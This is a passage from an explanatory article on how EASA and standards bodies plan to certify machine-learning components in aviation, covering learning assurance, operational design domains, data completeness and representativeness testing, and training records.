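# Learning assurance: how aviation regulators plan to approve machine-learning components

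## How aviation approves software, and why trained models do not fit

Learning assurance is a method developers use to show an aviation authority that a component containing a machine-learning model is safe to use. In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit a set of examples, whereas in conventional programming a person writes the rules. Aircraft makers and air traffic services want to use such models for tasks that are hard to write rules for, such as finding a runway in a camera image or predicting how fast an airliner will climb. But aviation authorities approve software largely by examining how people specified and wrote it, and people do not write a trained model in this way.

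Four bodies have done much of the work on this problem. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and equipment in the European Union, set out learning assurance. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is its counterpart in the United States. SAE International, an American standards organisation, has a committee on AI in aviation called G-34, and EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation electronics, has a working group on it called WG-114. The two groups have worked as a joint committee since 2019, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA.

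### Development assurance

To approve flight software, an authority asks for development assurance, which is confidence built up during development through written requirements, reviews, traceability and verification (checking that each product of the work meets its requirements). Testing the finished program and counting the failures is not enough for approval.

An applicant, the organisation seeking approval, has to supply more of this when a failure could do more harm. Engineers list the functions of the aircraft, work out the effect of each one failing, and assign each a development assurance level (DAL). Level A applies where a failure could be catastrophic, B where it could be hazardous, C where the effect would be major, D where it would be minor, and E where it would not affect safety. The computer that moves the control surfaces of a fly-by-wire airliner belongs at level A and the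 seat-back film system at level E. Each item of software or hardware then receives its own level, the item development assurance level (IDAL). At the higher levels, the applicant has to meet more objectives, and people other than the original developers must do more of the checking.

Developers derive each system's requirements from those of the aircraft, and each item's requirements from those of its system, following the SAE guideline ARP4754B (ED-79B in Europe). For a software item, they then follow the standard DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), refining the requirements until a programmer can code from them, and then writing the code. The process is drawn as a V, with requirements descending on the left and tests ascending on the right. Each level of testing checks the requirements opposite it.

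For example, a landing-gear warning system may be required to sound a horn when the aircraft is below 500 feet and the gear is not down. The programmer writes one condition with two parts, "height below 500" and "gear not down", and one instruction that sounds the horn. Traceability means that a reviewer can point to either line and name the requirement it implements, and can also start from the requirement and find the lines.

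The tests also come from the requirement, but the applicant must then measure how much of the code they exercise. This measure, called structural coverage, gets stricter with the level. At level C the tests must execute every statement. At level B they must also take every decision both ways, so that the horn sounds in one test and stays silent in another. At level A they must also show that each part of the condition can change the outcome on its own, which here takes three tests: 300 feet with the gear up (horn), 300 feet with the gear down (silence) and 800 feet with the gear up (silence). If the tests miss some of the code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something that nobody asked for. For example, the applicant could find a forgotten debugging branch that mutes the horn.

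### Where the method breaks

Suppose the item is a neural network that reports where the runway is in a camera image. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, replaces negative totals with zero, and passes the totals to the next layer. A programmer can write this arithmetic in a few dozen lines, which are easy to trace to requirements. But everything the network has learned about distinguishing a runway from a motorway is in the weights, and there may be millions of them. A reviewer cannot trace a single weight, say 0.137, to a requirement, because the training algorithm chose all the weights together to reduce the error on the training images.

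Structural coverage is no better suited to neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons of a network to some degree, so a single test case can yield 100% coverage. Processing one photograph runs every line of the arithmetic, and the step that replaces negative totals goes both ways many times. If an engineer swapped the trained weights for random numbers, the network would be useless, but its coverage would still be 100%. Counting branches tells engineers something about how the gear warning behaves because almost all of its behaviour lies in the branches of its code, whereas a network has hardly any branches.

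Bezzecchi and his co-authors, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, stress that a neural network's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and that similar inputs produce consistent responses. But the applicant cannot show how a written requirement leads to a particular part of the design. Some of the intended behaviour is never written down at all, because no one can list the pixel patterns that make up a runway in rain, at dusk or under snow, so the training images serve as that part of the specification.

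### The 2021 gap analysis

The joint committee's first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (AIR6988, 2021), reviews the existing standards for software, hardware and systems, assesses whether they are compatible with a typical machine-learning development, and outlines what a new standard would need. EUROCAE published it in Europe as *ER-022*. According to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, the publication concluded that existing standards are not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry would have to develop new means of compliance, which are methods that an authority accepts for meeting a rule.

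In their later presentation to the FAA, SAE International and EUROCAE identified three assumptions behind the older standards that machine learning does not meet. The first is that engineers work from knowledge captured in requirements and models, whereas machine learning starts from data. The second is that people design software and hardware that other people can explain and audit, but people cannot directly understand the complex design of a trained model. The third is that source code traces to functional requirements, but in machine learning the machine produces the lowest level of the design itself, with no direct link to functional needs.

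Bezzecchi and colleagues draw two further concerns from the same document. First, a model's quality depends on its training data, so a gap in the data can cause unintended behaviour that conventional checks have trouble detecting. Second, engineers describe a model's performance statistically, and the deterministic systems around it have to allow for that uncertainty. For example, a flight computer that receives a runway position from a network must cope with occasional errors of kinds that no one has listed in advance.

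Accounts differ slightly on how large a gap the committee found. Warwick reports that the standards are "not adequate", while Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. The milder version fits what followed, because EASA and the committee have both kept the old standards and added to them. EASA and the FAA have both endorsed the committee's concerns, though they have chosen different ways to deal with them, and any engineer can check the failure of coverage with one image and one network. These are reasons not to discount the finding, even though the same committee is drafting the standard that would fill the gap (ARP6983/ED-324).

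### EASA's answer and its definition

EASA had begun before the gap analysis appeared. Its first AI Roadmap, in 2020, made learning assurance one of four "building blocks" of trustworthy AI. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean explored what such assurance might involve in two reports, published in 2020 and 2021 as Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN). In spring 2021 EASA released a draft concept paper for comment, and Aviation Today (2021) quoted its proposal for "a new concept of 'learning assurance'". Issue 01 of the concept paper, released in December 2021, covered AI that assists a human. Issue 02, which AIN (2024) reported in early March 2024, added systems that share tasks with a human under that person's oversight. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications (NPA 2025-07) and an Issue 03, which EASA (2026) still called "Proposed" in a paper for a September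 2026 conference. The definition and objective numbers below come from Issue 02, which is guidance and not yet law.

In that document, EASA defines learning assurance as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that the developer has found and corrected the errors in "a data-driven learning process". With those errors corrected, the AI/ML constituent must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and have "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". An AI/ML constituent is a bounded group of hardware and software items that includes at least one trained model and the processing that prepares the model's inputs and handles its outputs. Generalisation is the ability to perform adequately on previously unseen data, and robustness is the ability to do so in adverse conditions.

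This definition has the same structure as the older definition of development assurance in ARP4754, which covers errors in requirements, design and implementation. EASA applies it to the errors a machine-learning developer can make in the choice of data, the labels, the training settings and the conversion of the model for the aircraft. EASA also explicitly adds generalisation and robustness. A rule that a programmer writes for heights below 500 feet applies at 137 feet even if nobody tested that height, but developers need evidence of how a trained model will respond at an untested point.

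EASA's aim has shifted slightly. The 2021 draft, as Aviation Today quoted it, described the main challenge as "providing guarantees" that training on sampled data would carry over to operations. Issue 02 describes the challenge as providing an adequate level of confidence.

### The W-shaped process

EASA replaces the V-shaped process of conventional development with a W-shaped one, which joins two Vs. In the first, the developer works from requirements through data and training to a verified model. In the second, the developer implements that model in the aircraft's hardware and software and verifies the resulting product. Before starting, the applicant writes a plan that describes each step and the proposed means of compliance (Objective DA-01).

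The applicant first sets requirements for the constituent (DA-02), including how accurate the runway position must be, how the constituent connects to its neighbours, and how it detects inputs outside its design range. The applicant also defines the operational design domain (ODD), which is the range of conditions the constituent is designed for, such as weather, time of day and camera brightness (DA-03), and sets data quality requirements (DA-04). Specialists then review all of this for correctness and completeness. Later steps will produce new requirements that don't trace to any higher-level requirement, such as a limit imposed by a particular type of model. EASA calls these derived requirements, and the applicant has to pass them back to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system (DA-08).

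Data management comes next. The applicant collects images that match the ODD, labels and cleans them, and divides them into three separate sets. The applicant uses the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to compare candidate models during training, and reserves the test set for verification (DM-06). Someone checks the data against the quality requirements at each stage, and the applicant must be able to trace every set back to its sources and repeat every operation on it.

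Before training starts, the applicant makes and records the decisions that will shape the model, a step EASA calls learning process management. These decisions include the type of model, the learning algorithm, the measure of error that training will minimise, the initial weights and the expected performance on each data set (LM-02). The applicant must also quantify how far performance in operation could differ from performance in development (LM-04), and confirm that the system cannot keep learning in service, because EASA does not yet accept models that do.

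Little of the guidance covers training itself. The developer runs the algorithm on the training set, measures the result on the validation set, changes the settings and repeats until the model reaches the expected performance, keeping records of the outcome (LM-05).

Learning process verification then uses the test set. The applicant measures the trained model's performance (LM-09), tests it against its requirements (LM-10), and checks how it responds to small disturbances and adverse conditions. If the results are poor, the developer may have to revise the data or the training settings. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set, in which case the applicant needs a new, independent one. This is because a developer who keeps adjusting a model based on its results on the same test images ends up fitting the model to those images.

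At this point the first V is complete, but the model still exists only in the format of the training software. Implementation turns it into an inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft's computer. Developers freeze the weights, remove the parts needed only for training, and may change the arithmetic to suit the hardware. They have to identify each transformation and confirm that it preserves the model's behaviour and performance (IMP-04).

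In inference model verification, the applicant repeats much of the earlier testing on the converted model, with the same test set (IMP-08), and checks whether the conversion damaged any of the model's properties (IMP-06). They also test the constituent on its target computer and inside its subsystem, with representative interfaces to the sensors and the other subsystems (IMP-11).

The last step below system level is called "verification of verification". The applicant confirms that the checks were correct and complete: that the test procedures were right, every discrepancy has a justification, the tests cover all the requirements, and the data sets cover the whole ODD (DM-08, LM-16, IMP-12). EASA notes that this work need not wait until the end, since developers will repeat parts of the W many times.

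Structural coverage did a similar job for conventional code. EASA gives no coverage measure for a model's weights, and instead has the applicant evaluate performance with "coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters", which describe the conditions in which the model operates. If this means ordinary pairwise testing, ten parameters with five ranges each give 45 pairs of parameters and 1,125 combinations of ranges, against nearly ten million combinations for the full grid. Testing 1,125 combinations is workable, particularly as one image covers many of them at once. Pairwise testing can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide, such as low sun, a wet surface and worn markings. EASA separately expects the applicant to check the model's stability across the whole ODD, which should catch some of these faults.

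Traceability changes similarly. The applicant can trace the model in the aircraft back to the trained model, then to the training settings and data sets, and from the data to the ODD and the system's requirements. This shows where a weight came from but not what it does, so EASA has separate objectives on explaining the model's behaviour.

### What stays under conventional methods

EASA's diagram of the W has a dotted line across it, with established development assurance above the line and the steps for learning below. The flow of requirements from aircraft to system stays above the line, as do the validation of the constituent's requirements and their final verification in the complete system (DA-10). EASA refers to ARP4754B for these activities. Safety assessment also keeps its principles, with extra guidance for AI. Parts of the system that contain no model follow the ordinary V while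 the model follows the W. Configuration management practices such as version numbers, change control and archiving now extend to data sets and the tools that processed them (CM-01).

Conventional methods apply again once the model is frozen. Turning it into software is then a programming task, and EASA expects the existing software guidance to cover it (IMP-05). The few dozen lines of multiplication and addition in the runway example therefore go through the same process as the gear warning. Existing guidance also covers many of the chips a model might run on, but not graphics processors, which developers commonly use for neural networks. Their internal timing and the interference between tasks are too complex for the present rules, and EASA says these processors will need their own guidance.

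## Defining the operating conditions and proving the data

A network that finds runways learns from images, so the applicant must show that the images match the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. EASA's DA objectives require the applicant to write down those conditions and the qualities the data must have, and its DM objectives require the applicant to collect and check the data. The wording of both groups may still change, because EASA (2026) took comments on the proposed Issue 03 until 12 August 2026.

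### From the operational domain to the ODD

The applicant starts from the operational domain (OD), the full range of conditions in which the whole system must work. Engineers describe it by listing parameters, the allowed range of each, and sometimes how often each value occurs. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts the parameters into three groups: the environment (temperature, wind, dust), the operation of the aircraft (altitude, speed, pitch) and the health of the system, such as whether it must keep working after a sensor fails. The paper describes its approach as one of the cornerstones of the standard that SAE and EUROCAE are drafting.

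The applicant then refines the OD into the ODD of the AI/ML constituent and traces each ODD parameter to its counterpart in the OD, if it has one (DA-03). Some parameters have none because they come from the sensor. For example, the requirements for a landing system may not mention blur from a vibrating camera, but blur affects the images the network receives. The ODD can have narrower ranges than the OD. If a landing system must work in heavy rain but the network is designed only for light rain, the rest of the system has to handle heavy rain. Occasionally a range is wider than in the OD, because training a model slightly beyond a limit can improve its performance near that limit. The range of one parameter can also depend on the value of another.

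Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a constituent used during take-off, whose ODD runs from a standstill to Mach 0.4 (four-tenths of the speed of sound) and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. They suppose there is too little data from take-offs below sea level to train on, so they restrict the model itself to altitudes of zero and above. The constituent then needs another way to handle the lower altitudes. This restriction is a derived requirement, and the applicant must validate it and work out its effect on the safety assessment (DA-09).

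The same example shows how an ODD can be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off. Either the product is not meant for cargo aircraft, or the engineers missed a requirement and the limit should have been higher, perhaps Mach 0.5. If they collected data only up to the written limit, the data would not reveal the mistake.

### Edge cases, corner cases and novelties

EASA wants applicants to pay particular attention to unusual data while they refine the ODD, and Kaakai and colleagues define the main kinds. Suppose the runway camera's ODD covers distances of 0.5 to 5 km from the runway and visibilities of 2 to 10 km. Most images fall well inside these ranges and are nominal. An image taken at exactly 5 km in 6 km visibility is an edge case, because one parameter is at its limit. A corner case lies at a vertex of the ODD, where the limits of several parameters meet. (The formal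 definition in the paper requires only "at least one" parameter at its limit, but the examples are vertices.)

Some corners are infeasible. The runway cannot be seen from 5 km away when visibility is 2 km, so the applicant would leave this corner out of the ODD. Data outside the ODD, such as an image taken at 8 km, are outliers.

Two other kinds of data are harder to catch. An inlier is a data point that looks normal only because someone made a mistake in handling it. If a technician records an image taken at 2 nautical miles as taken at 2 km, the recorded distance is within the range, so a range check will pass it. A novelty is inside the ODD on every listed parameter, but would have been outside it if the engineers had listed one more. For example, smoke from a wildfire could turn the whole scene orange while visibility and brightness stay within their limits. Comparing the data with the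 ODD cannot reveal a novelty, because the ODD lacks the parameter that would exclude it.

Such omissions are likely with images. EASA notes that applicants will have to define some parameters, such as weather conditions or the period of the year, by their meaning. Backgrounds are harder to define, and EASA says it is impossible to codify them all. An applicant can list "urban", "rural", "coastal" and "desert", but "rural" would cover both a straight canal beside a runway and thousands of harmless fields.

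EASA relies on expert review. Specialists in developing the constituent and integrating it into the system check that the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies are correct and complete, including those defined by meaning (DA-07). This is a reasonable use of experience, but it depends on a reviewer thinking of the canal. EASA also has the applicant reassess the ODD near the end of development (DM-08), when the model's errors may have revealed a missing parameter.

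### What the data must be like

From the ODD, the applicant derives the data quality requirements, or DQRs (DA-04). EASA takes as its starting point ED-76A, a European standard for processing aeronautical data such as navigation databases, and adapts it to machine learning. The DQRs cover:

- the accuracy, resolution and format of the data
- the quality of the labels
- protection against corruption in storage or transmission
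- permitted changes, such as anonymisation
- the origin of the data, and whether they still apply to the period of use
- completeness and representativeness
- the independence of the training, validation and test sets.

For the runway camera, a DQR might require annotators to mark each corner of the runway to within two pixels, or require every image to carry the date, the aircraft and the camera's serial number. The date matters because an airport may have repainted or lengthened its runway since the flight.

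The requirements get stricter as the assurance level rises. At higher levels EASA expects strict independence between the data sets, while for a low-criticality application it may accept some overlap between the test data and the other sets. If the data come from an outside supplier, the applicant can treat a later stage as their origin, but has to explain how the supplier managed them up to that point.

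The applicant also writes requirements for how inputs are processed in operation (DA-05). If the training images were cropped and rescaled, the aircraft's computer has to crop and rescale its images in the same way. The last item is a preliminary architecture of the constituent (DA-06), and the applicant validates all the items under DA-07.

### Collecting, labelling and preparing the data

The applicant identifies data sources and collects data from them in accordance with the ODD and the DQRs (DM-01). When a source holds more data than the applicant can use, the applicant samples it. A simple random sample of landings would contain few at dusk, so the applicant may prefer a stratified sample, which draws a set number of landings from each group of conditions.

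In supervised learning, where the model learns from examples with known answers, each image also needs a label (DM-02-SL). Annotators follow written rules that the applicant creates and reviews. These rules should cover cases such as a parked aircraft hiding one corner of the runway, because annotators who label it differently will give the network conflicting examples. The applicant may automate the labelling or send it to a contractor, but must still set the required label quality. In unsupervised learning, where the algorithm looks for patterns without known answers, only the test set needs labels (DM-02-UL).

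Next, the applicant defines the preparation steps (DM-03) and documents the cleaning (DM-04), which includes converting units, correcting errors, and handling outliers and missing values. EASA mentions two options for missing values: removing the record or filling the gap, generally with the mean. An applicant should be careful with the mean, because it can create an inlier, an error that looks like ordinary data. If a radar misses one position of a climbing aircraft, the data set's average altitude could place the aircraft thousands of feet too high or too low for a moment, but still within the normal range. EASA does require a mechanism to check that the data still meet the DQRs after each transformation.

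Some applicants then combine raw values into features that are easier for a model to learn from (DM-05), for example by turning positions and times into speeds. They should remove features that largely duplicate each other and rescale the values if the learning algorithm is sensitive to scale. Applicants mostly skip this step for image networks, which learn their own features. The applicant then divides the data into the three sets (DM-06).

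### Completeness

Throughout this work, the applicant verifies the data against the DQRs (DM-07). To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the space of ODD parameters into small blocks, called hypercubes, and counting the data points in each. An empty block is a combination of conditions with no data.

Suppose the runway camera has five parameters: distance from the runway, height, elevation of the sun, visibility and image brightness. If the applicant divides each into ten bins, there are 100,000 cells, one for each combination of bins. If each image were equally likely to fall into any cell, 200,000 images would leave about 13,500 cells empty, and filling every cell would take about 1.2 million. In practice, most landings take place in good visibility, so filling the rare cells would take far more images.

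With ten bins per parameter, each added parameter multiplies the number of cells by ten. At eight parameters, a million images could fill at most 1% of the cells. Finer bins also increase the count, and twenty bins for each of the five parameters give 3.2 million cells. Covering only pairs of parameters, rather than every combination, keeps the number of cells manageable.

| Parameters (ten bins each) | Cells in the full grid | Pairs of parameters | Cells needed to cover all pairs |
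|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 15 | 1,500 |
| 8 | 100,000,000 | 28 | 2,800 |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 45 | 4,500 |

Five parameters form 10 pairs with 100 cells each, or 1,000 cells in all, and a well-chosen set of little more than 100 images could cover them. But those images would fill only about 0.1% of the full grid and include about one in ten of the possible combinations of any three parameters. If the network fails in one of those combinations, the images would probably miss it. A test set of many thousands of images would include far more of the combinations, but by chance, with no guarantee of including them all. An applicant who wanted to be sure could cover every combination of three parameters, which is 10,000 cells in this example.

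Even when performance tests achieve the pairwise coverage that EASA asks for (LM-16, IMP-12), the test set must still cover the whole ODD with "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness" (DM-08). EASA doesn't say what level that is or how finely to divide the ODD into cells.

EASA also lists methods that don't need a grid. One is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most and plots the data along two or three of them. Points should fill the plot evenly. A gap may mean that examples are missing, but it can also mean that a combination of conditions never occurs. The method is useful for a first look, but the plot can hide gaps in the directions it leaves out.

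### Representativeness

A data set can be complete without being representative. Representative data have the same mix of conditions as real operations, and EASA describes them as sampled independently and "according to the right distribution".

For simple parameters such as altitude or time of day, EASA suggests standard tests of how well one distribution fits another. The chi-square test compares counts. For each category, the applicant takes the difference between the observed and expected number, squares it and divides by the expected number, then adds up the results:

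χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Suppose 10% of landings take place at dawn, 60% by day, 10% at dusk and 20% at night, and a set of 1,000 images has 60 from dawn, 700 from day, 60 from dusk and 180 from night. The four chi-squared terms are 16, 16.7, 16 and 2, which add up to 50.7. With four categories, the total for a representative sample would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time, so this set has too few images from dawn and dusk.

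The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test suits continuous parameters such as visibility. It compares the share of data below each value with the expected share and takes the largest gap. If 20% of landings take place in less than 5 km visibility but only 12% of the images were taken in such conditions, the gap is at least 0.08. For 1,000 images, the threshold at the 5% significance level is about 0.043, so this set fails too.

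Both tests need an expected distribution, which the applicant may not know for a new kind of operation. Their results also depend heavily on the size of the data set. With a million images, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold falls to about 0.0014, so the set will fail over a trivial difference, while a small set can pass despite a serious one. The tests assume independent samples, but successive frames from one approach are not independent, which also complicates estimates of performance on unseen data. A set can also pass on every parameter separately and still have the wrong combinations of parameters, for example if all its dusk images come from clear evenings. EASA warns applicants to set requirements for choosing a technique before they use one, so that they don't pick whichever test their data happen to pass.

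EASA considers that tests on simple parameters may be too shallow for images. It proposes the distribution discriminator, a framework from the 2020 report it wrote with Daedalean. A discriminator is a function that takes a data set and returns the probability that the set comes from the intended distribution. The applicant has to show that this probability is high for data sets from that distribution and low for others. The check requires only data known to be inside or outside the distribution, not labelled runways, and it works with any method of building the discriminator.

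Choosing the outside data is difficult. A discriminator that correctly rejects snow and night scenes may still accept images from a camera with a slightly different lens if nobody included such images in the check. The applicant again has to think of how the data could be wrong, though a discriminator may detect image differences that no ODD parameter describes.

### Correctness, traceability and independence

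Data can have the right mix of conditions and still be wrong. EASA lists errors that the applicant should look for, including errors already in the source, mistakes in cleaning or sampling, dependence on a single source, and differences between the sensors used in development and in service. It pays special attention to labels because they serve as the model's ground truth. If annotators consistently place the runway threshold ten pixels too far forward, the network will learn to do the same and will still score well on a test set that the same annotators labelled.

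Traceable data can still be wrong, but if someone discovers an error late, traceability and repeatable operations let the applicant repair it without starting again. Suppose the clock on one survey aircraft was an hour slow. With good records, the applicant can find every image from that aircraft and every data set that contains one, correct the sun elevation and rebuild those sets. This requires the raw files, the exact version of each script and any random numbers the scripts used.

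For safety-related applications, the applicant must allocate the test set independently, so that it shares no data point with the training and validation sets. This rule still allows nearly identical data points in different sets, such as two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart. The second frame barely tests a network trained on the first. An applicant can avoid this by keeping all frames from the same approach, or the same airport, in one set.

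Synthetic data, such as images from a simulator, can help fill empty cells. EASA also accepts data augmentation, which makes new examples by rotating, flipping or cropping existing ones. But it says the test set should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data where appropriate, such as at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. Synthetic data calls for caution because simulated fog, for example, may look different from real fog. The low-visibility cell would then be full, but the network might have learned to handle only the simulated version.

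EASA makes an exception for surrogate models, which are trained to reproduce the results of an existing calculation, and allows their test data to come entirely from a high-fidelity model. This makes sense because the calculation supplies the correct answers, whereas a simulated runway only approximates a real one.

### What the MLEAP project found

A two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), tried many of these methods on aviation data. The risk-management company Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out for EASA with European Union funding. The final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP Consortium, 2024), covers more than 80 references on completeness and representativeness. It identifies more than fifteen factors that influence both properties, including the system's intended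 behaviour, the labelling process and the balance of the data.

The researchers tested each method on a small, simple data set, then on larger, familiar ones, and finally on three aviation uses: a collision-avoidance system for drones (ACAS Xu), detection of lightning strikes and dents in photographs of aircraft, and transcription of air traffic control speech. The methods included principal component analysis, measures of entropy (how varied or complex the data are), neuron coverage and commercial tools.

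The researchers dismissed few methods outright, and got usable information from experiments on tables of numbers and images, but not on speech. No method could isolate the effect of even some of the fifteen factors, and the consortium describes the information from every method as "fuzzy". Almost no tools exist specifically for completeness or representativeness, so researchers have to adapt more general ones. The consortium concluded that no single method is enough and that experts have to interpret the results. In Issue 02, EASA likewise says that applicants must assess completeness case by case, with several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert work.

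The consortium's job was to find methods that applicants could use, so its doubts carry some weight. They also affect EASA's guidance, because in Issue 02 EASA cites several methods from MLEAP's interim report and expects the final report to supply criteria for how and when to use them. The final report came out two months after Issue 02 and includes a grid to help developers choose a method, but the consortium says this work is not prescriptive. An applicant and an authority can therefore still disagree about whether a data set is complete, with no agreed number to settle the matter.

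The project also found that completeness and representativeness can conflict. If one landing in a thousand is in thick fog, a representative set of 100,000 landing images has only 100 that show it, which may be too few to learn from. If the applicant adds 5,000 more, the network may handle fog better, but the set no longer matches real operations. The consortium recommends using the ODD to decide how to balance the two, and documenting the reasons. An applicant could also collect extra fog images for testing and weight the results by how often fog occurs, which would give a better estimate of the error rate in fog without distorting the overall error rate.

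In the consortium's practical approach, developers first use the ODD to decide what data to collect, then use the trained model's errors to find where the data fall short. This can catch problems that no one listed, but developers who use test-set errors this way will need a new test set.

### Counting cells in practice

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have since tried to make coverage of the ODD measurable. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) argue that EASA demands completeness without giving engineers a standard way to demonstrate it. They also criticise the ForMuLA report, which EASA and Collins Aerospace published in 2023, for proposing to count examples in subspaces of the ODD without specifying the size of the subspaces. The report's case study covered just two categories,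 mission pattern and operating environment, and the result was judged by eye.

Other measures also have problems. Engineers can draw the tightest boundary around all the data, but this doesn't reveal holes inside it. They can draw a sphere around each data point and add up the volumes, but the total depends on the radius and can exceed 100%. Statistical models of how parameters vary together can show which combinations are likely, but they don't reduce the number of combinations.

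Stefani and colleagues instead shrink the grid before counting. They group similar parameters, work out how the remaining ones depend on each other, remove combinations that are impossible or harmless, and divide what is left into cells. Each cell must contain at least one test scenario. A program lists the empty cells, and engineers create scenarios to fill them.

They tried this on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its five variables are the height difference between the two aircraft (100 bins), the vertical speed of each aircraft (32 bins per aircraft), the time until they are closest (60 bins) and the previous advice to the pilot (nine values). This gives 55,296,000 cells. The researchers cut this to 192,000 by using a single bin for the other aircraft's vertical speed and another for the previous advice.

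The researchers then removed cells in which a collision was impossible. The aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, and they count anything within 100 feet as a near collision. In ten seconds, the aircraft can close a vertical gap of at most 533 feet, so the researchers could drop cells with ten seconds left and a height difference above 633 feet. They also dropped cells in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This cut the number of cells by 60%, to 76,416.

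The 1.97 million existing records fell into only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.4%. Of the 76,416 cells that mattered, the data covered 2,001, or 2.6%. Low coverage is unsurprising because the researchers had not designed the original scenarios for it, but the result shows that the size of a data set is a poor measure of its completeness.

Stefani and colleagues say that their method discards no safety-relevant combination, but this seems too strong for the case study. The largest cut came from reducing two variables, the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice, to one bin each. Their data had the other aircraft in level flight, but real aircraft climb and descend, and the network could respond correctly after one piece of previous advice and wrongly after another. Removing diverging aircraft is also questionable. If an aircraft is descending away from another above it and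 the system wrongly tells the pilot to climb, the advice could cause a conflict.

The same problem would arise with the runway camera. On a normal approach an aircraft descends at about three degrees, so its height is about 260 metres at 5 km from the runway and about 50 metres at 1 km. If only three of the ten height bins are plausible at each distance, the grid shrinks from 100,000 cells to 30,000. But the removed cells would cover aircraft that have strayed from the normal path, and their pilots may need the camera most.

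Engineers also disagree about whether to put equal effort into every cell. RELAI, an older approach to software testing, chooses tests according to how often each condition occurs in use, so little effort goes to rare conditions. Stefani and colleagues would let an applicant leave out very unlikely combinations if the authority agrees. Equal effort is safer for rare but dangerous conditions, but it becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. Schäfer and Cichon also proposed a way to keep the number of combinations manageable, in a 2025 paper on automated driving. They split an ODD into smaller domains, called micro-ODDs, and build the argument for completeness from one domain to the next.

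Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient, because a full cell shows only that someone tested the condition, not that the model gave the right answer. Coverage also applies only to the listed parameters, not to the network's internal representation, where two similar images may end up far apart. Their case study was small, and they have yet to try the grouping step on a system with many parameters. The method works for parameters that engineers can put in numerical order, such as times of day converted to light levels. It leaves out categories with no such order, which for a runway camera would include the background of the image.

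## Training records and the step from trained model to aircraft computer

Once the data sets are ready, the applicant can choose a model and train it. In the LM objectives of Issue 02, EASA asks the applicant to record its decisions, how the training went and how chance affected the result. The IMP objectives cover the move to the aircraft's computer, where the same network can give slightly different outputs.

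### Decisions before training

The applicant first describes the model's architecture in the planning documents (LM-01), including any smaller models inside it. The applicant then sets out the requirements for training (LM-02). These cover the type of model, the learning algorithm, the activation functions (such as one that replaces negative totals with zero), the training hardware and software, and how well engineers will be able to explain the model.

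The applicant records the hyperparameters, which are settings that engineers choose because the algorithm does not learn them, such as the number of layers or the size of each adjustment to the weights. The applicant also records how the engineers will set the initial weights. These are usually random, because neurons that started with identical weights would all get the same adjustments and end up detecting the same thing.

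The loss function is the measure of error that the algorithm minimises, and the applicant has to describe how it relates to the performance metrics, since the two can rank networks differently. Suppose the loss for the runway camera is the average squared error in pixels, while the safety requirement is that no error may exceed 10 pixels. Network A is wrong by 3 pixels on every image, so its loss is 9. Network B is wrong by 1 pixel on 98% of images and by 20 pixels on the other 2%, so its loss is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 400 = 8.98. B has a slightly lower loss, but it exceeds the safety limit on 2% of images.

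The applicant also sets acceptable levels of bias, variance, robustness and stability, and the expected performance on each of the three data sets. EASA leaves the numbers to the applicant because they depend on the use, but it requires the disturbances in the stability requirement to be representative of the ODD. If camera noise can change a pixel's brightness by 3% in service, a requirement based on changes of 0.1% would be too easy to meet.

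Writing all this down first prevents an applicant from later choosing criteria that the model happens to meet. Even with fixed criteria, repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. If an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing a check by luck, and a developer trains 20 such models, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming independent results. Recording an expected result also helps to reveal mistakes. If a network does far better on the test set than predicted, the training set may contain some of the test images.

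LM-03 concerns the training software and hardware. An applicant who wants to claim that this environment reliably produces a correct model must document the claim and qualify the environment accordingly, which would be hard. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), an updated version of the second report by EASA and Daedalean, reports that the popular training framework TensorFlow had more than 9,500 C++ source files and 3,000 Python files in April 2021. Such frameworks often run on top of proprietary drivers, sometimes on rented machines that the applicant can't inspect. But the environment does not have to be very reliable as long as someone detects its errors. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the preferred approach is to rely on the environment as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen model.

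### Training curves

The records of training (LM-05) should include curves of the loss and the error metrics, along with the performance on the validation set.

The curves can reveal overfitting, where a network learns the peculiarities of its training images. Suppose that after 20 passes through the training set, the runway network's average error is 4 pixels on the training images and 5 on the validation images. After 60 passes, the errors are 1 pixel and 7 pixels. Because the later training made the network worse on images it hadn't trained on, the developer should use the weights from around the 20th pass, and a reviewer with both curves can check that choice.

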